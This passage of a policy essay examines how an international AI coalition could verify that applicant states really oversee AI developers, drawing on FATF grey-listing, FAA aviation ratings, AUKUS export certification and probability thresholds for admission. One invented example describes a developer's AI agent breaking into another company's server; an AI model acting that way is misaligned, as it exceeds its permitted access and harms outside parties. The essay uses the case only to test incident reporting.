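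The coalition should also consider who did the grading. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign groups such as SaferAI, and China was one of the countries assessed. The published criteria do not obviously favour China, and readers can check them. Still, a coalition should not let companies from an applicant state help write the assessment of that state.

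A government could also use the criteria to improve its grade with little effort. Once it knows that one investigation is enough, it can open one into a small foreign company and let it lapse. The coalition can make this harder by looking beyond public records, since a government that wants to join has a reason to open its files and let assessors speak to its officials and developers.

### Reading the regulator's case files

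Assessors can ask for a numbered list of every case the regulator has opened, choose some at random and read the files in full. For each case, they would look for what prompted it, what evidence the regulator demanded, what the developer said and what changed afterwards. Cases the regulator closed without action deserve particular attention because political pressure is most likely to appear there.

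Assessors who read a small sample of files can find a common fault but will often miss a rare one. Suppose a regulator has 100 files and mishandled 20 of them. A random sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including at least one mishandled file. If the regulator mishandled only five, the chance falls to about 42%. Many AI regulators will have far fewer than 100 files on frontier developers, so assessors can read them all.

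The easiest way for a regulator to mislead assessors is never to open a file on an embarrassing case. Assessors can counter this by starting from events the regulator doesn't control, such as model releases, incidents reported in the press and complaints from employees, and asking for the file on each. If there isn't one, the regulator should be able to explain why.

Officials could also write a file after the event and backdate it. The dates in the regulator's document system may reveal this, and so may the developer's copies of letters in the file. Forging both sets of records would require the developer's cooperation. A developer that expects to benefit from its country's membership might well cooperate, especially if the state owns it. Assessors should therefore look for a third record of at least a few events, such as a data centre's visitor log or an outside tester's invoice.

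### Interviewing people separately

Inspectors and the people they inspect should remember roughly the same events. Assessors can interview an inspector, a safety engineer at the developer and a former employee on the same day, in separate rooms and without their managers present. Questions about particular events are more useful than questions about policy. For example, assessors can ask when the regulator last visited, which document it requested that the company did not want to hand over, and who had to change something as a result.

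If an inspector describes a demanding visit that nobody at the company remembers, the visit may have been a formality. Smaller differences between their accounts mean little, because people forget dates and companies often think an inspection less important than the inspector does. A former employee may have a grievance or outdated information, so assessors should look for documents that support a serious accusation.

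Governments and companies can coach their staff, offer only loyal people for interview, send a lawyer to sit in, or remind everyone about confidentiality agreements. Assessors should pick names from a full staff list that includes recent leavers, and get a written promise from the government and the company that nobody will suffer for talking. They should be suspicious if several people use the same unusual phrases. In a country that jails critics, the promise will reassure few people, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that all is well.

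### Unannounced exercises

An exercise shows whether officials can use their powers at short notice. Assessors might call the regulator's duty officer on a Saturday night and say that somebody is copying a developer's model weights to a server abroad. They would time how long the regulator takes to reach the developer, find an official with authority to act and issue an order. The developer would also show that it could carry out the order, for example by cutting off a test server. Assessors could also arrive at a data centre without warning and count the chips.

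Multinational exercises on AI incidents still seem to be uncommon. Only 7 of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment reached the top two tiers for sharing risk information and holding joint exercises across borders. To reach those tiers, a country had to have taken part in at least one such exercise and have an information-sharing agreement or joint safety notice with another country. Countries have more experience with multinational exercises in public health. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise that tested how countries would share information and mobilise staff in a major disease outbreak.

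A government can game an exercise by finding out the date or by keeping a well-trained team that handles only exercises. It could also prepare signed orders with the company's name left blank. To make this harder, the coalition can agree on a window of several months and tell only a few of its own staff the date. It can also declare the best-known official unavailable, change the scenario halfway through, and return with a different scenario later in the year. The applicant will also need protection, such as a code word that lets officials confirm that it is a drill before they shut down anything real.

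Even a well-designed exercise tests whether officials can act more than whether they are willing to. Ordering a developer to stop a pretend release costs nobody any money, so a minister who would approve that order might refuse a real one against a company that employs thousands of people. Assessors have to go back to real disputes for evidence of willingness.

### Tracing a real incident

The coalition can choose one real incident and reconstruct who knew what on which day. This is slow, but it tests reporting, investigation and enforcement together, under conditions nobody arranged for the assessors.

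Here is an invented example. A developer tells the regulator on 22 March that one of its AI agents broke into another company's server. It says it discovered the break-in on 20 March, so the report seems prompt. Assessors then put together the following dates:

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent enters the server | The victim's access log |
| 5 March | An engineer recognises what happened and tells a colleague | Internal messages |
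| 12 March | The head of safety learns of it | Calendar and meeting notes |
| 20 March | Lawyers decide that the company must report it | Legal memo |
| 22 March | The company tells the regulator | The regulator's inbox |
| 30 April | The regulator asks its first question | The regulator's case file |

The company knew about the incident for 17 days before it told anyone outside. The regulator then took more than five weeks to respond, which may be the more serious failure, because the coalition is relying on the regulator to act. If the regulator had discovered the earlier dates itself and penalised the company, the same incident would count in the applicant's favour.

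The method would also work for well-known cases, such as the Hugging Face breach. Assessors could find out what the EU's AI Office learned in the four months before OpenAI's second set of answers arrived, whether it could have moved faster, and whether anything officials did made a repeat less likely.

Companies can game the trace by keeping awkward discussions out of writing, routing them through lawyers to make them privileged, or defining "discovery" as the end of an internal inquiry. Governments can offer an incident they handled well. The assessors should choose the incident themselves and start with records held by the victim or another outsider, which the company cannot edit. They should also trace a minor incident as well as a famous one, because regulators try harder when a case is widely publicized.

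### Adding up the evidence

The coalition will end up with several pieces of evidence of very different value. To weigh each piece, the coalition can estimate how much more often it would turn up in a country with real oversight than in one whose oversight exists only on paper. The numbers in the calculation below are invented.

Suppose the coalition starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the applicant's oversight is real. It then learns three things.

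| Evidence | How often real regimes have it | How often paper regimes have it | Chance that oversight is real, after this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI law in force | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A record of enforcement | 70% | 20% | 79% |
| A pass in an unannounced exercise | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Having a law multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06, because paper regimes nearly always have one too. The enforcement record multiplies them by 3.5 and the exercise by 4, which brings the odds to about 15 to 1, a 94% chance. Failing the exercise would instead have divided the odds by 4, more than cancelling out the good enforcement record and lowering the chance from 79% to 48%.

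The 94% figure is too high because the calculation treats the enforcement record and the exercise as independent, which they probably aren't. A government that badly wants the chips and is competent enough to stage a few enforcement cases is also likely to rehearse for an exercise. Paper regimes that have produced an enforcement record will therefore pass the exercise more often than paper regimes in general.

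Suppose that 60% of the paper regimes that can stage enforcement pass the exercise, while only 10% of other paper regimes do. The overall pass rate for paper regimes is still 20%. Suppose also that 85% of real regimes with an enforcement record pass. For an applicant that already has such a record, passing the exercise now multiplies the odds that its regime is real by 85/60, or about 1.4, instead of 4. This raises the chance from 79% to 84%, rather than to 94%. If every paper regime that could stage enforcement could also stage the exercise, a pass would leave the chance at 79% or slightly below.

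The assessors can also introduce the same problem. A team impressed by the case files may mark the exercise generously. Using a different team for each test, and not telling the second what the first found, would help. So would choosing tests that an applicant would have to fake in different ways. For example, rehearsing a drill does not change the access log of a foreign company that one of the applicant's developers attacked.

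The result also depends on the starting probability. The wide gap between laws and results in FATF's ratings doesn't translate directly into a probability for AI oversight, but it is a reason to start below 50%. If the coalition started at 20%, the same three pieces of evidence would bring it to only 79%, even if it treated them as independent. Whether that is enough depends on what the new member would receive.

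The coalition could replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones before the first application arrives. It could run the exercise in founding states to see how often regulators already trusted by members fail it. For the other column, it could hire former officials to build a convincing paper regime, complete with staged cases and coached staff, and see whether the assessors noticed. If they were often fooled, the coalition would know to put less weight on a pass.

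## Who decides, and how findings become a verdict

The coalition's assessors will have grades, case files and an estimate of the probability that the applicant's oversight works. Somebody then has to turn these into a decision. The table compares four existing arrangements for doing so.

| | Who gathers the facts | Who decides | What a good result brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | European Commission | European Commission, after a vote by member states | Free flow of personal data |
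| FATF | Experts from other governments | Member governments together | No direct benefit, but a very bad result can lead to the grey list |
| Aviation | A UN agency's auditors, and often a state's own inspectors | Each state for itself | Airlines can add flights to that state |
| AUKUS arms trade | US State Department | US State Department, which must justify its decision to Congress | Arms exports without a licence |

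The European Commission judges reforms that it negotiated itself. FATF's member governments are more independent of the country they assess, but they know that the country may later help to assess them.

### Aviation: shared standards, national decisions

A country that lets foreign airlines land has to rely largely on regulators abroad, because its own inspectors see the planes only briefly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the safety standards and has audited national regulators against them since 1999. It publishes scores and can issue a public warning, but it cannot ban an airline; each country decides whose planes may land.

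In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators. It began to plan this programme after a plane from the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed in New York in 1990, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*, the programme started in August 1992 and judges a country's ability to apply ICAO's standards, rather than the safety of each airline.

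The FAA assesses a country when one of its airlines applies to serve the United States and the country has no rating or a failing one (FAA 2018, slides). Its inspectors work through a checklist built on ICAO's eight "critical elements". Five concern what the state has set up: aviation legislation, detailed regulations, an organisation to oversee safety, qualified technical staff, and guidance for them. The other three concern what the regulator does: licensing and certifying, surveillance, and getting safety problems fixed. A coalition could divide its own checklist the same way.

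A country that meets the standards is in Category 1, and one that doesn't is in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, though they may face more ground inspections. They cannot add flights or let American airlines sell seats on their planes under the American airlines' own flight numbers.

The FAA normally visits the country, but it can also use other reliable sources to supplement or replace its assessment, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*. The United States therefore uses the same ICAO standards as other countries but does not have to accept ICAO's findings.

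Assessors can reach different verdicts on the same country, as they did with Thailand. ICAO published a warning about Thailand's regulator in June 2015. In December the FAA moved the country to Category 2, but the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States in 2015, so neither the FAA nor Thailand had much reason to hurry.

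Such differences do limited harm in aviation, since each country controls its own airports. They would be much more dangerous with shared model weights, because the most lenient member could admit a state that then leaked the weights.

Small states that share a regulator also receive the same verdict. Six Eastern Caribbean countries have a joint aviation authority, and the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists all six in Category 2. If several applicants relied on the same AI inspectors, a weakness in that team could likewise disqualify all of them.

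### AUKUS: one partner certifies the others

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with its partners' help, and the three countries plan to develop other military technology together, including AI. Most American companies that export weapons or related technical data need a licence from the State Department. In December 2023 Congress offered to exempt trade with the two partners, provided their export controls were "comparable" to American ones.

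Congress had reason to be careful even with close allies. In the 1990s, China and Iran exploited Canada's exemption from US export controls to obtain American equipment, according to Defense News' *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions* (2024). The State Department narrowed the exemption in 1999 and widened it again in 2001, after Canada improved its controls.

The U.S. Code contains nine elements of a comparable system, and Congress required Australia and the United Kingdom to satisfy seven:

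- American approval before American items go on to a third country
- binding commitments from everyone who receives the items about how they will use them
- a watchlist or similar procedure, and full cooperation with American law enforcement
- a list of controlled items that covers everything the exemption would release
- controls on exports of technology, including by phone or electronic media
- controls on passing unclassified defence information to foreign nationals
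- rules on violations and penalties

Congress left out arms brokering and cooperation to stop other countries from acquiring weapons. It added controls on military training and required each partner to exempt the United States from its own export controls in return.

The State Department had 120 days to decide. Bonnie Jenkins, a senior department official, told lawmakers that such a review typically took six to 12 months, according to Nextgov's *US reviews export controls in Britain, Australia for high-tech arms sales exemptions* (2024). On 19 April 2024, a day before the deadline, the department declined to certify Britain or Australia. It said it wanted to consult industry first and expected to finish within another 120 days.

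This explanation satisfied few of the people waiting for the exemption. *Is State Dept.'s AUKUS trade certification delay a sign of choppy waters* (Breaking Defense, 2024) reports that an Australian industry representative said Australia had met every requirement. Bill Greenwalt, a former Senate staff member, could not tell whether the refusal was a negotiating tactic, the work of opponents inside the department, or incompetence. Senator James Risch interpreted the refusal as a finding that the allies' controls were not comparable and called it "deeply misguided".

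The refusal was probably correct under the wording of the statute. A partner had to have "implemented" a comparable exemption for the United States, and in April neither country had even published a draft. Australia had only just enacted its new export law. The department could have said this publicly. The statute already required it to name each element a country had failed and the actions needed to fix it, but only in a report to two congressional committees.

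The partners closed the remaining gaps over the summer. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Exchange of Notes on the Agreement* (2024), dated 5 August, the United Kingdom agreed not to let American items leave the three countries without permission. It also promised to exempt the United States by 16 August and to let the State Department approve which British companies could use the new system.

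Another clause dealt with the risk that the Americans had misunderstood British law. The United Kingdom confirmed a written description of the relevant rules and promised to report within two weeks if a court or other public authority interpreted them differently. An AI coalition could similarly ask an applicant to confirm, for example, that its definition of "developer" includes government laboratories, and require it to tell the coalition if a court later disagreed.

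The State Department certified both countries in a letter of 15 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2024). The United Kingdom published its exemption a day later, so the finding relied partly on a promise. The American exemption took effect on 1 September. BNN Bloomberg's *US Eases Export Controls for AUKUS Alliance With Australia, UK* (2024) reported that Australia's government expected the American exemption to remove the need for about 900 permits covering A$5 billion of trade.

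Even after a positive finding, the United States limited who could receive technology and which technologies they could receive. Australian and British companies have to become authorised users, and more than 700 organisations had done so by the end of 2025. The United States also keeps a list of excluded technologies. In a three-month check, about 18% of licence requests for the two countries fell under that list, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). A coalition could likewise admit a state but approve recipients individually and withhold its most dangerous models.

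Copying the AUKUS test has two problems. The first is that nearly all its elements are rules and procedures, so a state could satisfy most of them without showing that it had ever caught an illegal export. The second is that Canada's exemption had failed in practice, and this kind of test covers practice least.

The test also measured the partners against American law, and nobody certified the American system in return. Australia had argued that its controls were already comparable. The United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* criticises the partners for copying American controls instead of agreeing on a standard for all three countries. The country that supplies most of the technology can impose these terms, and a coalition that depends on one country's models should expect that country to try to impose similar ones.

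### Who should decide for an AI coalition

Whether members should decide separately or together depends on what the coalition shares. If each member sells its own chips, each can read a common assessment and decide for itself, as governments do in aviation. If members share a copy of a model, they should decide jointly, because one member's mistake exposes all of them. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would issue a single certificate. This would avoid conflicting verdicts but give a lot of power to whoever controls the organisation.

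If admission required a unanimous vote, one member could hold up an applicant to extract an unrelated favour. If it required only a simple majority, members that hope to sell to the applicant could outvote the country whose model is at risk. A reasonable compromise would be to require a large majority for admission and give each developer's home country a separate right to withhold that developer's weights.

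### Combining several grades

Whoever decides needs a rule for combining the assessors' grades. Suppose a small applicant state gets the following grades on the four illustrative outcomes for AI oversight, using FATF's scale with low as 1 and high as 4:

| Outcome | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | High | 4 |
| Testing and restraint | Substantial | 3 |
| Custody of weights and chips | High | 4 |
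| Incidents | Moderate | 2 |

The applicant's average is 3.25, so it passes if the coalition requires an average of at least 3. It fails if every outcome must reach at least "substantial", because its grade for incidents is lower. It passes if only supervision and custody must reach "substantial".

Swapping the grades for custody and incidents leaves the average at 3.25, and the applicant still fails the test on every outcome. But it now also fails the test on supervision and custody, because the coalition would be sending weights to a state that guards them only moderately well.

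Like Prabhakar and colleagues' overall score, an average can hide a serious gap behind good grades in other areas. It also gives the step from low to moderate the same weight as the step from substantial to high, which nothing in FATF's definitions supports.

Requiring a minimum rating on every item avoids this problem but makes the result more sensitive to assessors' mistakes. Suppose an applicant deserves at least "substantial" on every item, and assessors have a 10% chance of wrongly rating it lower on each. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of passing all four items is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With two items it would be 81%, and with 11, as in a FATF evaluation, it would be about 31%.

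The coalition would therefore do best with a short list of items that every applicant must pass. Congress did something similar when it picked seven of the nine elements for AUKUS. The list should depend on the benefit. Custody is essential for a state that would hold model weights, but matters less for one that would only use a model online. Grades on the other items still count as evidence about whether the oversight is real.

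Members should agree on the list before the first application. Once they know an applicant's grades, they can choose a rule that produces the verdict they want.

### How sure the coalition has to be

Passing the required items doesn't prove that the applicant's oversight is real, so the coalition also needs to decide how much doubt it can accept. Let *p* be the probability that the oversight is real, *B* the coalition's gain from admitting a state with real oversight, and *L* its expected loss from admitting one whose oversight exists only on paper. Treat rejection as neither a gain nor a loss. Admission is then worthwhile on average if

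*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

For full entry, where the new member receives a copy of the weights that the coalition can never recover, the loss might be 20 times the gain. In that case *p* has to exceed 20/21, or about 95%. For supervised online access, the loss might be only five times the gain, so *p* has to exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

The applicant with an estimated 94% chance of real oversight qualifies for limited but not full entry. If the coalition gave full entry to 100 such states, it would gain 94*B* from the 94 with real oversight and lose 120*B* (6 × 20*B*) from the others. With limited entry, it would lose only 30*B*, well below its gains.

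The 94% was too high, however, and the other estimates from the same evidence make even limited entry doubtful:

| Estimate | Limited entry (83%) | Full entry (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 94%: evidence treated as independent | Yes | No |
| 84%: allowing for states that can stage both enforcement and exercises | Barely | No |
| 79%: evidence treated as independent, but starting from 20% instead of 50% | No | No |

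Nobody can measure *L* and *B* precisely, but the coalition may not need exact values. At 94%, full entry is worthwhile only if the loss is less than about 16 times the gain. Members who disagree about the exact ratio might still agree on whether it is above or below 16.

The formula also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **The cost of a wrongful rejection.** A rejected state with real oversight might take its developers into a rival group. If that costs the coalition *C*, the threshold becomes *L* / (*L* + *B* + *C*). When *C* equals *B* and *L* is 20 times *B*, the threshold drops from 95% to 91%, and the applicant at 94% qualifies for full entry.
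- **The option to wait.** One more piece of evidence that multiplied the odds by just 1.4 would lift the applicant from 94% to nearly 96%. More testing may be cheap compared with a leak, but a coalition that keeps testing until the applicant passes will eventually admit almost anyone.
- **Partly effective oversight.** A regulator may control companies well and military laboratories not at all. The formula treats such a regime as either real or empty.
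- **The number of members.** Among ten members that each have a 95% chance of real oversight, the chance that at least one is a paper regime is about 40% if the cases are independent. A coalition that could not survive a single leak would need a higher threshold as it grew.
- **Who gains and who loses.** The country that sells chips to a new member collects much of the benefit, while a leak could harm every member and many countries outside. A seller voting in its own interest will accept a lower probability than it should.

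The threshold is still useful because it makes members state their assumptions. A government that supports full entry for an applicant assessed at 80% has to argue either that the assessors underestimated the applicant or that the harm from a leak would be less than four times the benefit of admission.

### When politics overrides the assessment

The EU used an equivalence finding as leverage against Switzerland. EU investment firms generally had to trade shares inside the EU or on a foreign exchange that the European Commission had recognised as equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia with no end date, but it recognised Swiss exchanges for only one year. It tied any extension to progress on a separate treaty about Switzerland's overall relationship with the EU.

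The Commission extended the recognition by six months, then let it lapse on 30 June 2019 because the Swiss government had not approved the treaty. It did not claim that Swiss supervision had become worse. Switzerland responded by banning EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, which moved that trade to Zurich and let EU firms trade the shares there without breaking EU rules. The Swiss government abandoned the treaty talks in 2021, so the Commission had made its finding less informative about stock exchange supervision without getting the treaty.

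FATF handled a political decision more openly. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended Russia's membership, saying that Russia's actions violated FATF's core principles. It did not lower Russia's ratings from the 2019 evaluation, several of which were good, and it still expected Russia to apply the standards. Ukraine also wanted FATF to blacklist Russia, but the suspension did not do so.

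Anyone who reads FATF's two decisions on Russia can tell which concerned its membership and which concerned its financial controls, though critics can fairly say that a body concerned with money laundering was punishing a war. A coalition may also have good reasons to reject a state with working oversight, such as that state's espionage against a member. It should state those reasons openly, without changing the grades it gave the state's oversight.

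An assessor's slight leniency towards a friendly state is harder to spot than an open political decision. The best research on such leniency comes from other fields. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten's *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018) examines the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. The study found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but when they criticised a partner, the partner accepted their recommendations more often than similar ones from other states.

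Andreas Fuchs and Kai Gehring, in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (2017), compared how nine agencies from six countries rated governments' debt. Most of the variation in ratings reflected the condition of the rated countries. But agencies also favoured their home countries, and countries with close economic and cultural ties to home, beyond what the economic data justified. Geopolitical alignment did not seem to explain the bias. An AI coalition that screened assessors only for military alliances might therefore miss the economic and cultural ties that matter more.

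A technical agency with a fixed checklist can fail an ally. The FAA kept Israel in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012 and Mexico from 2021 to 2023, although both have close ties with the United States. The FAA could still be biased, since it might have downgraded a less friendly country sooner.

Even a slight bias could change a verdict near the threshold. If friendly assessors rate an ally at 85% when the evidence supports 80%, the ally would wrongly qualify for limited entry.

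### Remedies for bias

The easiest remedy is to publish reasons. The AUKUS statute is a good template. It requires a refusal to name the failed elements and the actions needed, in an unclassified document that can have a secret annex. The coalition should publish the unclassified part for both admissions and refusals, and give public reasons whenever it departs from the assessors' advice. A government could still write plausible reasons for a biased decision, but other members would have something specific to check.

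Assessors from outside the applicant's bloc are less likely to favour the applicant, but they may be hostile to it or want to learn its secrets. A coalition of close allies might have no members outside that bloc. It could hire assessors from neutral states, give them access to the regulator's files but not the developers' secrets, and let any assessor publish a dissent.

How the coalition selects and pays assessors may matter as much as their nationality. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied how selection and pay affected environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements.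 These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied than auditors chosen by the factories.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment alone would have worked. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgement about a regulator. Still, a coalition could make all the same changes by assigning assessors at random, paying them from a common budget and sending a second team to recheck some of their findings.

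Separating the finding from the decision would make political pressure easier to see. The assessors would publish their grades and their estimate of *p* before the members voted. Members could reject an applicant with a *p* of 97% or admit one with a *p* of 70%, but they could not change the estimate. FATF's procedure is weaker because the governments that adopt a report can also change its ratings. Separation does not protect assessors from political pressure if they hope to work for one of the governments later, so the coalition would also need rules on what they may do afterwards.

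An applicant should be able to appeal to reviewers who took no part in its assessment. The reviewers could correct factual errors and order a new visit if the assessors broke the procedure, but they would leave the political choice to the members. A fixed time limit, such as 90 days, would keep appeals from taking years, as challenges to EU adequacy decisions have.

If only the applicant could appeal, appeals would correct wrongful rejections but not wrongful admissions, since no state would appeal against its own entry. Each member, and perhaps any assessor who dissented, should therefore be able to challenge an admission. The coalition would have to hold back the model weights until the appeal was over.

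## Conditional entry, monitoring and grey-listing

An applicant may fall just short of the coalition's test, and a member that passed may later repeal its law or stop enforcing it. A coalition that could only admit or expel states would handle both cases badly. FATF uses a middle option, the grey list, which names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by set dates.

### From a bad evaluation to removal from the list

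FATF's procedures send a country to its review group, the International Co-operation Review Group, if an evaluation produces any of these results:

- The country is non-compliant or partially compliant on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has either of those ratings on three or more of six core Recommendations, such as those on customer checks and on reporting suspicious transactions.
- It gets a low or moderate rating on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, and at least two are low.
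- It gets a low rating on six or more outcomes.

Belgium's 2025 evaluation came close to the third threshold. The country had nine moderate ratings and would have entered the review if two of them had been low.

The process then has seven steps:

1. The country normally has 12 months after FATF adopts its evaluation to work on the most important problems. FATF does not list it during this time.
2. One of four regional groups, made up of government experts, reviews the results. A country that has fully or largely dealt with every priority leaves the process without ever appearing on the list.
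3. Otherwise, the group negotiates an action plan with deadlines, and FATF asks for a high-level political commitment to it.
4. The Plenary adopts the plan and FATF names the country publicly.
5. The country reports its progress, usually at every second Plenary, or at every Plenary if it misses most of its deadlines.
6. Once the group considers the plan complete, at least five people visit the country, normally for two days. They meet officials, private firms and a minister.
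7. The Plenary decides by consensus whether to remove the country. A regional body or FATF itself continues to monitor it.

If a country refuses to commit or makes too little progress, FATF can ask governments to have their banks check customers from that country more carefully. It can later call for countermeasures, such as closing bank branches. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the separate blacklist for these cases.

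Two features of the final check would be risky for an AI coalition to copy. One is that everyone on the visiting team is supposed to have taken part in the earlier talks with the country, so the team knows the plan well but is also judging its own work. The coalition could send a second team that had no part in negotiating the plan. The other feature is that the visitors check that the country has begun reforms and is sustaining them, which is a lower standard than a good effectiveness rating.

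### The current list and the 2024 changes

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. At the end of October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. FATF added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), so 18 remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen.

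FATF treats missed deadlines unevenly. It has told Vietnam to make tangible improvements by February 2027 or it will consider further steps. Haiti committed to its plan in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023, and all their deadlines have passed, but in its June statement FATF (2026) only encouraged both to continue. Haiti's government has lost control of much of its capital to gangs, so leniency makes sense there. But a coalition that was equally lenient would be leaving its models in a country it knew could not protect them.

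In 2024 FATF changed which countries it reviews first. A country that meets one of the four thresholds now gets priority only if it is a FATF member, has a high income, or has a financial sector above $10 billion (up from $5 billion), measured by the money in circulation and in bank deposits. The change spares most of the UN's least developed countries, and FATF (2024) expected it to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the new round. Those that enter the review can have two years of observation instead of one.

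FATF's announcement and its procedures differ on when to exempt least developed countries with larger financial sectors. The announcement exempts such a country unless FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. The October 2024 edition of the procedures, which FATF has since amended, exempts it only if the review group agrees that it does not pose a significant risk. If governments disagree about the risk, the country is therefore exempt under the announcement but not under that edition of the procedures. A coalition should decide what happens when its members disagree before it has a particular state in mind.

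### How much listing costs a country

Most of the cost of being grey-listed by FATF comes from banks and investors becoming more cautious, and from the EU and the UK, which use FATF's lists when they draw up their own lists of high-risk countries. FATF itself does not ask banks to treat grey-listed countries differently.

The most widely cited estimate of this cost comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper. It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had listed. It compares capital inflows during the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after with inflows at other times. Because many other things affect inflows, such as interest rates and credit ratings, the paper uses an algorithm to select, from 2,842 candidates, the control variables that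 best predicted either inflows or listing.

One study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 3.6% of GDP.

The figure is easy to misread because it compares inflows with quarterly GDP. A drop of that size lasting one quarter would equal about 1.9% of annual GDP. The estimate also depends on the period chosen, and falls to 4.8% if the window covers only one quarter on each side. Listings account for only 0.7% of the observations. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct for this by resampling the data to change its mix and got similar results, but resampling can't add new cases.

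Kida and Paetzold also summarise five earlier studies by Kudrle; Farias and de Almeida; Balakina and colleagues; Collin and colleagues; and Morse. More recently, the Inter-American Development Bank published *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*

| Study | What it covered | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | Bank flows in 38 tax havens | Little systematic effect |
| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | 36 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean | Foreign direct investment lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
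| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | Bank flows in 126 countries | No consistent effect on net flows, but more money leaving |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | International payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments to the country, no consistent effect on payments from it |
| Morse (2019) | Bank flows in 39 countries | Inflows lower by about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows in 81 countries | Inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
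| *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* | Bank and capital flows | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The last estimate is probably the most reliable, because one of its methods compares flows just before and after FATF publishes a decision. It could be somewhat too low, since firms that expect a listing may react before the announcement. Listing probably reduces inflows, but by less than the often-cited 7.6%.

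The effect also varies between countries. The Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025) notes that Croatia seemed relatively unharmed by its listing in 2023. S&P raised the country's credit rating in September 2024, while it was still on the list. But the fear of losing money can influence governments even if the loss would be small. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study, reports that businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply.

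### More laws or better practice

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse tested whether listing speeds up law-making. She found that it led more countries to make the financing of terrorism a crime, and she attributes this to pressure from banks and investors. Her study is good evidence that listing produces laws. But passing a law is the easiest thing for a government to offer, and her result doesn't show that police and prosecutors enforced the new laws.

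FATF's action plans require more than new laws. Angola, for example, has to show that it is investigating and prosecuting more money laundering, and Bosnia and Herzegovina has to impose dissuasive penalties on banks. These demands probably change what officials do while FATF is monitoring them. It is harder to tell whether the change lasts, because FATF doesn't issue new effectiveness ratings when it removes a country from the grey list. The Basel Institute on Governance points out that Cambodia, Nicaragua, Panama and Pakistan have been on the list more than once. Some may have slipped back, or FATF's standards may have risen.

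### South Africa on the grey list

South Africa's evaluation, published in October 2021, found the country non-compliant or partially compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, well above the threshold for review. During the observation period the government concentrated on legislation. In December 2022 it enacted a law amending five others on matters such as trusts and company ownership, and a second law on terrorism.

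FATF grey-listed South Africa anyway on 24 February 2023. The action plan had 22 items in eight areas, and most of the items were about results. The country had to show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering, and in police use of financial intelligence. It also had to supervise non-financial businesses better, find out who really owned companies, and seize more criminal assets.

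South Africa had completed 5 of the 22 items by February 2024, 16 by October 2024 and 20 by February 2025. The last two required more investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing. FATF accepted both in June 2025, its team visited in late July, and the Plenary removed the country from the grey list in October. South Africa continues to work with FATF to sustain the improvements.

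The new laws took just over a year, but the rest of the plan took another two and a half. If FATF had looked only at legislation, South Africa might never have been listed. The pressure of listing therefore seems to have produced more than new laws, although nobody can know what the government would have done without it. A rise in prosecutions also doesn't prove that money laundering has fallen. The next full evaluation will be a better test because it will rate South Africa's results again without the pressure of the list.

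### Harm to poor states

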